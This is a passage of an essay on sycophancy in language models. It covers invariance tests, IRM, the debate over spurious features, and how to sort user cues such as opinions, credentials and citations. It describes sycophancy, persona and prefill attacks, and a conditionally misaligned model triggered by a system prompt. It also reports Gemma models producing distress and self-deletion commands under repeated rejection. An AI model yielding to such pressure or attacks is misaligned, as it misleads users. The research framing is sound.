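Testers can use the same kind of editing to check a model without training it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which borrows from software testing. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should leave the output alone, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline. In a directional expectation test, the edit should change the output in a known way. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases. Testers don't need the correct label for the original text in either kind of test, because they only compare two outputs.

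The 2021 survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* similarly separates invariance tests from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the correct label. It says an invariance test examines a property that "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant". The test can show that a model reacts to the property, but that reaction is a fault only if the analyst is right.

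Four edits to the melting-point prompt illustrate the difference. The starting prompt contains the question and "I think it's B".

| Edit | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Change the user's option from B to D | Keep answering C, if users are guessing |
| Change "highest" to "lowest" in the question | Switch to A, iron |
| Add "Sorry, I meant the lowest" from the user | Switch to A, iron |
| Add the handbook page | Keep C, and be at least as confident |

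A model that ignores everything users add to a question passes the first, second and fourth tests and fails the third. The fourth is weak because it only rules out movement in the wrong direction. Many of CheckList's directional tests have the same weakness. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only when a positive phrase lowered the sentiment score by more than 0.1, so a model that didn't react to the phrase would pass. To catch a model that ignores evidence, a developer has to require a minimum movement, or use questions that the model gets wrong without the evidence.

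Contrast sets address this by scoring related edits together. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked the experts who build test sets to make small changes to their own test items, usually ones that change the correct answer. One item states that two similarly coloured dogs are face to face, which is true of the picture shown, and changing "dogs" to "cats" makes it false. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every version right. Models did worse on the edited items than on the originals in all kinds of tasks, by up to 25%. If the four versions in the table above formed one contrast set, neither a model that always agrees with users nor one that always ignores them could be consistent on it.

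A good score on a contrast set is still limited evidence. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues say these sets have only "negative predictive power": they can show that a model is wrong near a test item, but can't confirm that it is right, since nobody can write every possible variation. They also advise against choosing edits based on where a particular model fails, because the set would then reflect that model's quirks.

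### Counterfactual invariance

Invariance tests examine one edit at a time. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the property that such tests are looking for. Let $Z$ be the feature that should not matter, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$, with all else fixed. Counterfactual invariance means that the predictor, $f$, gives the same output whatever value $Z$ takes:

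$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

If $Z$ is the option a user names, an invariant model gives the same answer whether the user names A, B, C or D. Consistency training on these prompts enforces this invariance directly.

Veitch and colleagues focused mainly on cases where nobody can produce the edited texts. They asked what patterns counterfactual invariance implies in ordinary data, and found that these depend on whether the text causes the label $Y$ or $Y$ causes the text.

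In their first graph, the label causes the text ($Y \rightarrow X \leftarrow Z$). For example, a viewer's rating of a film ($Y$) and the film's genre ($Z$) both shape the viewer's review ($X$). A predictor that ignores genre should then satisfy $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, so its predictions are independent of genre among films with the same rating. It would be wrong to require independence across all films regardless of rating. Suppose that 80% of the romantic comedies in a dataset have high ratings, and 40% of the horror films do. A perfect predictor gives high ratings to the same percentages, so its predictions vary with genre even if it doesn't use genre.

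In the second graph, the text causes the label ($Z \rightarrow X \rightarrow Y$). Visitors to a shopping site read a review and vote on whether it is helpful, and $Z$ is how positive the review sounds. Some other factor may also link $Z$ and $Y$. For instance, people who buy books might write happier reviews and click "helpful" more often. The right condition is $f(X) \perp Z$, without conditioning on the label. Suppose a predictor uses only the quality of the writing, and positive and negative reviews are equally well written. Its predictions are then the same, on average, for both. Among reviews with many helpful votes, however, its predictions differ, because a negative review is less likely to be about a book and so probably needed better writing to get its votes.

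In a third case, the text causes the label, but the link between $Z$ and $Y$ comes from data selection. If that link is purely spurious, the first condition applies again. The two conditions usually can't both hold, so an analyst has to decide which causal graph is true before choosing a condition.

To enforce a condition, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss that measures how much the model's predictions differ across values of $Z$, either over the whole dataset or separately for each label. In one experiment, they changed "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that these words carried a meaningless signal, then trained BERT to predict the star rating. With the penalty that matches this case, where the label causes the text, changing the signal flipped only 1.4% of predictions. The lowest rate with the wrong penalty was 2.8%, and accuracy dropped badly. In another experiment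 where the label causes the text, this time with natural reviews, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore.

Both conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance but don't guarantee it. Invariance can also remove too much. Part of the text may depend on both $Z$ and $Y$, and Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant predictor excludes that part "even when this information is useful in every domain". For a user who believes the answer is B, this part would include their reasons, which change with the user's stance but, when they are good, also depend on what is true. A model that is invariant to everything a user's belief changes would have to ignore those reasons. A developer who wants invariance only to the bare opinion therefore has to keep the reasons fixed when changing the answer the user favors.

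### Three users who name the same answer

Veitch and colleagues say it is not obvious how to apply their method to question answering, but causal graphs still help distinguish users who look alike. Let $Y$ be the correct option on a two-option question and $S$ the option the user names.

| User | Graph | How often the user is right | How often a model that ignores the user agrees with them |
|---|---|---|---|
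| Has looked the answer up | $Y \rightarrow S$ | 90% | 74% |
| Guesses | No link between $Y$ and $S$ | 50% | 50% |
| Is influenced by something that also influences the answer | $Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow S$ | 90% | 74% |

The last column assumes a model that reads only the question and is right 80% of the time, whatever the user says. It agrees with the first user 74% of the time, when both are right ($0.9 \times 0.8$) or both are wrong ($0.1 \times 0.2$). This model is invariant to the user's opinion, so a high rate of agreement is not a sign of sycophancy.

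A developer who wants a model to ignore the user's suggested answer might require $f(X) \perp S$, so that the model chooses B equally often whether the user says A or B. If users suggest the two options equally often, the model must then agree with them exactly half the time. With a user who is right 90% of the time, such a model can be right on at most 60% of questions, because it must often contradict the user when the user is correct. A better condition is that, among questions where B is correct, the model chooses B equally often whatever the user says. But a model that ignores users can still fail this test, because some questions are hard for everyone and it will do worse on the ones users get wrong. Running the same question with different options in the user's sentence avoids both problems.

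These checks show whether the user's opinion affects the model, but not whether it should. That depends on how the user formed the opinion. If the user has looked the answer up, the opinion is good evidence and the model should use it, whereas it can ignore a guess without losing anything.

The last user is harder to deal with. Suppose a chemistry teacher always sets questions whose answer is the metal they taught that week, and a student who remembers nothing else about the lesson names that metal. The week's topic ($U$) determines both the correct answer and the student's answer. The student is usually right and could have the same record as someone who knows the subject. To tell the two apart, the teacher would have to ask about a different metal, because only the student who knows the subject would change their answer.

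While the teacher keeps this habit, the student's opinion is evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1. It could be worthless with another teacher. Whether a model should use the opinion depends on where people will use the model, and no causal graph of the training data can determine that.

### Looking for what stays the same across groups

With data from several teachers, a developer could check whether the student's opinion stays reliable. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) automates this by keeping the relationships that are stable across datasets and discarding the others. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) explains the method with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture, so a classifier learns to recognize grass and fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on pasture and 90% in another's, the link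 between cows and grass varies but the link between cows and their shape does not, so a classifier trained with IRM learns to use shape.

Each group of data is an environment $e$, with average loss (or risk) $R^e$. The model has two parts: a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

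The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible in every environment at once. If the features include grass, the best classifier for the first country differs slightly from the best one for the second, so grass has to go. Since this problem is hard to solve, Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

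Here $\Phi$ makes the whole prediction and $w$ only rescales it. If rescaling the predictions would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero, which adds a penalty weighted by $\lambda$ to the training objective.

For prompt cues, the environments could be groups of users, such as experts and beginners, or different platforms and subjects. IRM tests whether a cue's reliability is constant across environments, so it can reject an informative cue. Suppose users in one environment are right 90% of the time on two-option questions and users in another 70%. Their opinions are informative in both, but IRM would discard them because the correct probability to attach to an opinion differs between the two. If the prompt also contained each user's track record, the model could keep the opinions, since a user with a 90% record would be equally reliable in either environment.

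An uninformative or misleading cue can also pass a test of invariance. In the training prompts of Irpan and colleagues, the user always names a wrong option. If a developer trained a model on the correct answers to such prompts in every environment, the rule "the user's option is wrong" would hold in all of them. IRM would provide no basis for discarding that rule, and the model could learn to rule out whatever users suggest.

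The choice of environments is therefore critical. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so nothing can be learned from comparing them, while splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations. Their guarantee for linear models requires more environments as the number of parameters grows, although two were often enough in their experiments.

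In Colored MNIST, a well-known test of invariant learning, the colour of an image resembles a user's opinion attached to a question. The model has to classify handwritten digits as low or high, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so the digit alone predicts the label only 75% of the time. Each image is also coloured, and the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. An ordinary model learns to use the colour and fails the test.

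Later work found IRM unreliable even on such simple tasks. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) divided a similar dataset into environments in two ways, and IRM did no better than ordinary training with either. A model given the images in greyscale "worked perfectly". Someone had decided that colour was irrelevant and removed it, as a developer does when giving a model a clean prompt.

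*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that IRMv1 failed most clearly when colour rather than the digit was the stable feature. The equivalent for cues would be a question that the user can answer more reliably than the model, such as one about their own work. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) gives a theoretical reason for concern. With one environment, every representation satisfies IRM's invariance constraint. Even with several, a model can satisfy the constraint in training and achieve a lower loss than the best truly invariant model, so IRM selects the wrong model.

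### The dispute over what "spurious" means

These methods all assume that some features are spurious, but researchers disagree about which ones. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give the broadest definition in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. "Amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, but it can also be sarcastic or follow "not", so the word alone should not determine the label. In their ideal dataset, each label would be equally likely given any single word.

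They also provide a statistical test for departures from this ideal. If a feature appears $n$ times, and a proportion $\hat p$ of those examples have a given label when chance would produce $p_0$, then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

A developer can run this test on a set of training cues. Suppose 400 four-option prompts contain "I think it's" followed by an option. If the suggested options were chosen at random, about 100 would be correct. If all 400 are wrong, the observed share correct is $\hat p = 0$, the share expected by chance is $p_0 = 0.25$, and $z \approx -11.5$, which is too far from zero to be explained by chance. A model trained on this data would learn that the user is always wrong. Chua and colleagues avoided this by choosing the suggested options at random.

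A balanced dataset doesn't prove that the cue is irrelevant, however. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) uses a small artificial grammar to show that a word can be correlated with the label without being causally relevant to it, or the reverse. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a positive review, even though replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change the sentiment. Conversely, if "was" and "wasn't" appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, neither word predicts the label, but swapping them reverses the meaning.

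User opinions, like "wasn't", can be uninformative on their own but useful in combination with other text. Suppose that on a set of two-option questions, half the users are right 90% of the time, and the other half make deliberate mistakes to test the model and are right 10% of the time. Overall, users are right half the time, so their opinions pass the test in *Competency Problems*. But a model that could use other text in the prompt to distinguish the two groups could reach 90% accuracy by agreeing with the first group and disagreeing with the second. Eisenstein concludes that defining spuriousness meaningfully requires knowledge of the task.

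Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give a more practical way to apply that knowledge, using two probabilities for each feature. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if we replaced the feature in an example that has it. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, so a model has to read it but shouldn't decide on that word alone.

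Their experiments compared an irrelevant feature, "!!" at the end of a sentence, with the overlap in wording between two sentences, which is often necessary for deciding whether one follows from the other. After training on balanced data, RoBERTa performed about equally well with and without "!!", but its performance still varied a lot with the amount of overlap. Erasing information about "!!" from the model's internal representation had little effect on accuracy, while erasing information about overlap caused a large drop. This may be a concern for methods such as ACT, which match internal activations. If the model needs the user's statement in combination with something else in the prompt, removing the statement's trace from the activations could do harm that a test on bare opinions would miss.

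These two questions are harder to apply to factual cues. Deleting "I think it's B" doesn't change which metal has the highest melting point, so the opinion has a probability of necessity of zero. But so does the handbook page, since altering its figures wouldn't change tungsten's melting point. The problem doesn't arise for sentiment, where the label describes the text itself. For facts about the outside world, the label has to be the answer that the prompt and the model's prior knowledge best support. The handbook page can then be necessary, and so can a reliable user's opinion. But finding that answer requires weighing the source's reliability against the model's confidence, so the causal test can't replace the likelihood ratio.

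### Swaps that should change the answer

Fairness researchers met the same difficulty with edits that look harmless. Garg and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied classifiers that detect toxic comments. Such a classifier should give "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same score, so they trained models with a penalty for differences between the two scores. But changing "That's so gay" to "That's so straight" removes the insult, and with it the reason to label the comment toxic. They call pairs whose correct labels differ in this way asymmetric counterfactuals. One of their remedies was to apply the penalty only to comments that people had labelled non-toxic, where they expected fewer asymmetric pairs.

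Titles produce asymmetric pairs as well. Swapping "I'm a metallurgist" for "I'm a florist" should make no difference to a question about football, but it may matter for a question about alloys if enough of the people who claim the title really have it. Likewise, "I think the meeting was on Tuesday" and "My neighbour thinks the meeting was on Tuesday" deserve different weight if only the user was there. A developer who applies one swap to every question in a dataset will include some such pairs, and consistency training on them teaches the model to discard useful information.

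In computer vision, researchers call the resulting fault excessive invariance. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen et al., 2019) showed that an image classifier's output can stay the same when the image is changed to show a different class. Most earlier work on robustness had looked for the opposite fault, where a change too small for people to notice alters the output.

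Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that training a classifier to be less sensitive to irrelevant changes can make it ignore relevant ones. Developers of robust classifiers usually choose a distance and train the model to keep its answer for every change smaller than that distance. Sometimes a change this small turns an image into what people recognize as a different digit, and the robust model keeps its old answer.

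The length of a remark added after a question is a poor guide to whether it should change the model's answer. "Sorry, I meant the lowest" is as short as "I think it's B", but it changes the correct answer from tungsten to iron. Joshi and He note that training on edits that preserve the label makes models less over-sensitive, and training on edits that change it makes them less under-sensitive. Basic consistency training uses only edits that preserve the label.

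### Which checks carry over

Most of these checks need little adaptation when the cue is an answer stated by the user. A developer can count how often the user's answer is correct, both in the training prompts and in real conversations. They can change that answer while keeping the question and any reasons fixed, and change the question while keeping the user's sentence fixed. Adding corrections and documents that must change the model's answer will expose a model that now ignores what users write.

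None of these methods automatically discovers which features are relevant, so applying them to prompts won't do so either. Kaushik and colleagues relied on crowd workers to know which words to leave alone, and Veitch and colleagues need an analyst to choose the feature and the causal graph. IRM comes closest, but only if the data vary in the right ways and someone has divided them into suitable environments. Invented users can't provide that variation, because the developer decides how often they are right. A developer without records of real users therefore has to assume how reliable users are before deciding which of their statements the model should ignore.

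## Drawing up the list of cues to ignore

Before generating any training prompts, a developer has to list the cues the model should learn to ignore. Several research groups have published the cues they used and described the wording and results in detail, but most give little reason why a model should ignore them.

### The cues in published training sets

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, used one kind of cue, a professor's opinion. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as that "this movie is great" is, or is not, positive sentiment. In each prompt, a user with an invented name, age and university claims to be a professor with a PhD in linguistics and agrees or disagrees with the claim. Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models to give the true answer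 whatever the professor's opinion.

Their premise is that the truth of a claim is independent of the user's opinion. That holds in their data because they constructed the data that way. A real professor of linguistics would nearly always be right about the sentiment of a four-word sentence, but in these prompts an expert's opinion is no evidence of the right answer, even on the expert's own subject.

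They removed every claim that a model got wrong when the prompt contained no opinion, because a model that can't tell true claims from false ones can't learn that the truth is independent of the user's view. It may instead learn to answer at random whenever the prompt contains an opinion. The filter also leaves only questions that the model can answer without the professor's help.

For a test on unfamiliar material, Wei and colleagues wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Without an opinion in the prompt, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them. When a supposed professor of mathematics agreed with the sums, the models tended to agree too. After training, the larger models again rejected nearly all of them, while the smallest always agreed. No sum in the test was correct, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored perfectly. Wei and colleagues acknowledge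 this limitation and report that, in early trials, their models couldn't reliably recognize correct sums even without an opinion in the prompt.

Chua and colleagues also trained on one cue, a user's suggested answer, but they used 64 paraphrases of it and a negated version ("I don't think the answer is..."). They then tested eight cues that were absent from training, because it is hard to predict which cues will appear in use. The average effect of these cues fell by 37%, but only by 20% when the training prompts used a single wording. One of the eight was "Are you sure?". For the other seven, the table shows how many percentage points each cue added to GPT-3.5's rate of choosing a particular wrong answer, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of judgements that changed when the two options swapped places.

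| Cue | What the prompt contains | Before BCT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | A wrong answer on the model's side of the chat | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong example | The same question, already "solved" with a wrong answer | 36 | 10 |
| Wrong argument | Reasoning that supports a wrong option | 67 | 59 |
| Black squares | A square beside each right answer in the solved examples, then beside a wrong option | 52 | 21 |
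| Hindsight | Solved examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, then a bet whose outcome doesn't match its odds | 34 | 25 |
| Distracting fact | A remark about the first letter of a wrong option | 14 | 6 |
| Position | Two texts to compare, in either order | 51 | 49 |

Some of these cues look like evidence to anyone who sees only the prompt. If a black square has marked the right answer in every solved example, a sensible reader will expect it to mark the right answer again. Chua and colleagues partly addressed this by adding disclaimers. They told the model to ignore any wrong labels in the solved examples, and they had the user say they didn't know whether the argument was correct. A model that disregards a labelled example after such a warning is following an instruction, whereas without the warning it might be right to use the example.

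Chua and colleagues kept cues that influenced the model's answers but went unmentioned in its responses. They dropped two that hardly changed GPT-3.5's answers, including a set of solved examples whose answer was always A. They also left out a set of opinion questions because the model's responses included explicit statements that it was answering from the user's point of view. These choices suit a study of hidden influences on reasoning, but they don't show which influences are unjustified, since good evidence also changes a model's answers.

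Gautam and colleagues extended the list well beyond opinions. In their framework, choosing the added text amounts to choosing a threat, and they added four threats to sycophancy and jailbreaks:

- **Persona attacks.** Up to 32 biographical facts, each harmless on its own, lead the model to take on the identity of someone such as Hitler and to answer as he might.
- **Prefill attacks.** Someone writes the opening words of the model's own reply, such as "Sure, here's a tutorial", and the model continues from there.
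- **Frustration.** A user rejects the model's answers for up to 20 turns without giving a reason. Gemma models then produce text that resembles distress, and sometimes issue a command to delete themselves.
- **Conditional misalignment.** Earlier training has taught the model to misbehave after a particular system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation), and someone restores that prompt.

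BCT greatly reduced all four. Models should ignore these additions mostly because they lead to harm. For example, facts about Hitler's life aren't evidence for or against silencing dissent, so reading them shouldn't change a model's view of it.

Even so, a model can learn to ignore too much of the added text. A method that matches activations in the model's feed-forward layers also stopped the model from adopting personas. But in a blog post on the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues report that this model could no longer engage constructively with biographical facts about harmless people. The frustration cue is also only partly irrelevant. Twenty rejections are no reason for distress, but they do show that the user is unhappy with the answers, so Gautam and colleagues wanted the model to stay calm and keep engaging. This training made it worse at refusing jailbreaks, where continuing to engage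 is the wrong response.

### Four grounds for ignoring a cue

Most of these entries rest on stipulation, meaning the designer declares the cue irrelevant. In their blog post, Gautam and colleagues give the example that a model shouldn't change a correct answer because a user says a Harvard professor would prefer a different one. As with the math expert and 2+2, this is hard to dispute only because the model's first answer is correct, and a developer often can't confirm that during training. Stipulation takes no effort and works well for cues that nobody would defend, such as the first letter of an option.

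In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) argue on causal grounds that a model behaves rationally when it revises its answer after new evidence or a compelling argument, but gives in to social pressure when it responds to a user's certainty "absent any new content". To test this, they add remarks to a question and vary only the user's stance and wording. They divide the rate at which the model takes a position when the user leans towards it by the rate when the user leans away, and the score is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. If a model says yes to 60% of questions after "I think it's yes" and to 6% after "I think it's not", the ratio is 10 and the score is 1.

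In tests on six models, the score was mostly positive and generally rose with the certainty that the user expressed. Commands had the most consistent effect. When Llama 4 Scout had to choose the better of two answers to a question, its score rose from 0.28 after a tentative command to 1.83 after a confident one, but stayed close to zero when the user phrased the same leaning as a question. A cue list containing only "I think" sentences would therefore leave out the wordings that affect models most.

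The causal argument assumes that a user's certainty carries no information. If users who write "I'm certain" are right 90% of the time and users who write "I think maybe" are right 60% of the time, a model should give the first group more weight. Bhalla and Gligorić tested moral disputes, debate questions and comparisons of quality, which had no answer key, so their results show that certainty has an effect but not how often the certain users were right.

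To find that out, a developer would have to measure how reliable a cue is in real use. None of the training sets above is based on such a measurement. The developer would need logged conversations in which a user states an answer and someone can later establish the truth. The most useful are those where the user and the model disagree. Suppose that in 1,000 such conversations the model is right 750 times, the user 150 times, and neither 100 times. The model should then generally keep its answer. But if most of the 150 cases are about local rules or the user's own equipment, the developer should leave those topics out of the training prompts.

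Measurements like this also go out of date. Models improve, so a user who was worth following last year may not be this year. People also adapt to what works. If a model trusts anyone who writes "I'm a nurse", more people who aren't nurses will write it, and the claim will become less reliable.

The fourth ground is a developer's written policy. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by source, with the company's fixed rules first, followed by system messages, application developers, users, and finally guidelines that context can override. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have "No Authority", and any instructions in them "should be ignored" unless someone with authority has told the model to follow them.

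This ranking determines whose instructions the model follows, not whose statements it believes. A web page with a table of melting points has no authority to direct the model, but it is still good evidence about metals. A developer who took "No Authority" to mean "train the model to answer as if this text were absent" would teach it to disregard its own search results.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the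 new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. This makes the examples less useful for drawing up a cue list, because the easy cues need little guidance.

A policy also describes how a company wants its models to behave, and they may not behave that way yet. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI models on 596 short conversations that cover the whole Model Spec. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. They caution against reading much into the absolute figures, since the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often each situation arises. Even so, consistency training teaches a model to copy its own responses to prompts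 without the cue, and some of those responses will break the policy.

A developer will probably need more than one of these grounds. Measured reliability is the best ground for factual questions, because it estimates the quantities in the likelihood ratio. The causal argument is a reasonable substitute when two prompts differ only in tone and nobody has data on whether tone predicts accuracy. Policy is the right basis for preferences and instructions, where the issue is what the user may ask for. If stipulation is the only ground, the developer should record it as an assumption so that someone can check it later.

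### Verdicts on twelve common cues

The list should mark each cue as one to ignore, weigh or obey. A model ignores a cue if it gives the answer it would have given without it. It weighs a cue if it lets the cue change the answer as far as the cue's reliability justifies, and obeys a cue if it lets the cue change the task. Sorting cues only into "ignore" and "follow" would not separate opinions from instructions. Wei and colleagues found that Flan-PaLM-8B, which Google had trained to follow instructions, repeated users' opinions 26% more often than the model it came from. They suggest that the training data may not have distinguished opinions from instructions, so the model couldn't either.

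| Cue | Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bare opinion: "I think it's B" | Ignore | Weigh it when users know the subject better than the model does, as with their own work |
| Bare doubt: "Are you sure?" | Obey, as a request to check | Change the answer only if the check finds a mistake |
| Repeated insistence: "No, it's B" | Ignore | Weigh it if the user has looked something up in the meantime |
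| Preference about a fact: "I hope it's B" | Ignore | Applies to any fact that doesn't depend on what the user wants |
| Preference about a recommendation: "I love the look of platinum" | Obey | The facts in the reply stay the same |
| Claimed credential: "I'm a metallurgist" | Weigh | Only where people who claim the title tend to know something the model doesn't |
| Claimed consensus: "Everyone says it's B" | Ignore | Weigh it if the model can check the claim and the people judged independently |
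| "Research shows it's B" | Ignore | Weigh it once the user names a study that the model can check |
| Reported tool result: "My calculator gives 412" | Weigh | Give it more weight if the tool suits the question and the output comes straight from the tool |
| Quoted document | Weigh | Judge it by its source, and don't follow instructions inside it unless the user asks |
| Worked argument | Weigh | Check the steps; if one fails, the argument no longer supports its conclusion |
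| The model's own earlier answer | Ignore | Weigh it if it came from a search or calculation that the model can't repeat |

Ignoring several of these cues is only approximately right, since even an opinion given without reasons is often weak evidence. On general-knowledge questions, slightly miscalibrated confidence is worth accepting to get a model that doesn't change its answer in response to such cues.

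The model's own earlier answer adds nothing new if the model produced it from the same knowledge it has now, even though it may seem to deserve more trust than a stranger's. The model may not have produced it, since OpenAI lets developers send "assistant" messages that the assistant never wrote. Chua and colleagues similarly put a wrong answer on the model's side of the chat, and prefill attacks use the same technique.

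The list has an entry for "research shows" because it is one of the strongest known cues. Bhalla and Gligorić note that, in an earlier benchmark of factual and medical questions, rebuttals with citations were the most effective way to get models to change their answers. A model should weigh a citation by what it can confirm about the study. Anyone can type a citation, and a model that can't look up the study has only the user's claim that it exists. Ignoring all citations would be a mistake, though, because a real one can be excellent evidence.

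A model can usually check a worked argument itself, so arguments aren't a suitable cue to ignore. Chua and colleagues counted any movement towards the argument's conclusion as bias because every argument in their test was wrong. The large effect, 67 points before training and 59 after, suggests that GPT-3.5 was copying reasoning it should have checked. Chua and colleagues suspected this too, and thought it might explain why BCT helped so little. Training a model to answer as if the argument were absent might lower the bias score, but it wouldn't teach the model to find the flawed step.

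### Credentials and false premises

A claimed credential can be relevant to the answer, to how the model writes the reply, and to what it is willing to disclose. It should not affect the model's answer to whether 1 + 1 = 956446, because the model can do the sum and a mathematician's agreement would not make the equation true. But if the model is unsure how an unusual alloy behaves when welded, and metallurgists usually know, a claim to be a metallurgist may deserve some weight.

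It can also change how technical the reply should be. If a nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, the figure must be the same as for anyone else, but the reply can use clinical terms and skip the basics. OpenAI allows this kind of adjustment through its guidelines, which contextual cues can override without an explicit instruction. In its example, a user overrides a default against swearing by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate.

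Including credentials in the cued prompts affects the choice of method. BCT teaches the model to write to a metallurgist exactly as it writes to someone whose background it doesn't know, whereas RMCT would let the style of the reply change.

The developer needs a separate written policy for cues that affect what the model discloses. When someone claims to be a doctor to get information that the model normally withholds, the main concern is how much harm would follow if the claim were false, and a likelihood ratio for the answer doesn't measure that harm.

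False premises are harder to classify as cues to ignore. Suppose a user writes, "Since titanium has the highest melting point of these four metals, how should I machine it into a part for my furnace?" The premise pushes the model towards a wrong answer, as "I think it's B" does, but it also shows that the user chose titanium for its heat resistance. A model that ignored the premise would describe how to machine titanium and leave the mistake uncorrected. The model should correct the premise and help the user reconsider the choice of metal.

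Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call the failure to do this "premise endorsement". The term includes replies that never explicitly agree with the user but proceed as if the premise were true. They count a response as sycophantic only if the user has given a cue, the response has moved towards it, and the movement has made the response less accurate, for instance by dropping a needed correction. Their long list of cues includes leading questions, emotional framing, claims of expertise, pushback and assumptions presented as fact. None of these is off limits in itself, and changing an answer because of new evidence doesn't count as sycophancy.

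Li and colleagues' rule works well for judging a finished response, although they have so far tried it on only 48 items. It is less useful for building a training set, because the developer has to decide what to do with a cue before there is a response to judge. OpenAI returned to the subject in August 2026, when it clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

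A false statement can also be part of the task. If the user writes, "Suppose titanium melted at 4,000 °C. Which of the four would then have the highest melting point?", the right answer is titanium. Likewise, if a user asks for an exact copy of a sentence that contains an error, the model should keep the error. Chua and colleagues found that BCT may make models worse at such tasks. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tests that require a model to repeat users' mistakes, while scores on an ordinary test of instruction-following stayed about the same.

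### Splitting a message that contains both pressure and a reason

Real messages often contain several cues at once, and whether to ignore each one has to be decided separately. Suppose a user asks for the total cost of three items at \$30 each plus \$5 for delivery, and the model omits the delivery charge and answers \$90. The user replies, "I'm an accountant, and this is the third time I've had to say this. It's \$95. You left out the delivery charge."

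| Part of the message | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "I'm an accountant" | Ignore for the total, since the model can do the sum |
| "This is the third time I've had to say this" | Ignore for the total, though an apology may be in order |
| "It's \$95" | Ignore until the model has redone the sum |
| "You left out the delivery charge" | Weigh, by looking for the charge in the first message |

The first message includes a delivery charge, so the model should add it and answer \$95. It should reach the same answer if the user leaves out the first two parts. If the first message had contained no such charge, the model should have kept \$90, however annoyed the user was.

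The user's reason can also be better than their conclusion. If the user had written, "It's \$100. You left out the delivery charge", the model should still answer \$95, accepting the reason but not the figure. A developer who checked only whether the model adopted the user's figure would record this as resistance, even though the model had changed its answer for a good reason.

Treating the whole message as pressure would be worse, because the training target would then be the mistaken \$90.

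### A procedure for sorting cues

A developer can sort most cues by going through four steps for each separate part of a message:

1. **State the task.** Write down the question, what makes an answer to it right, and who is likely to ask it.
2. **Ask whether the cue is evidence.** Among these users, would the cue be likelier if the answer it favours were true? Use records of real conversations if they exist, and otherwise write down the assumption.
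3. **Ask whether the cue changes the request.** It might add a preference, correct the question, set up a hypothetical or ask for a check.
4. **Assign a verdict.** Obey a cue that changes the request, within the limits set by higher-ranking instructions. Weigh a cue that is evidence. Ignore a cue that is neither.

The limits in the fourth step matter when instructions conflict. In one of Guo and Wolfe's test conversations, a developer tells the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three to choose from. The user's request is clear and harmless, but the model should still write only one, because the developer's instruction ranks higher.

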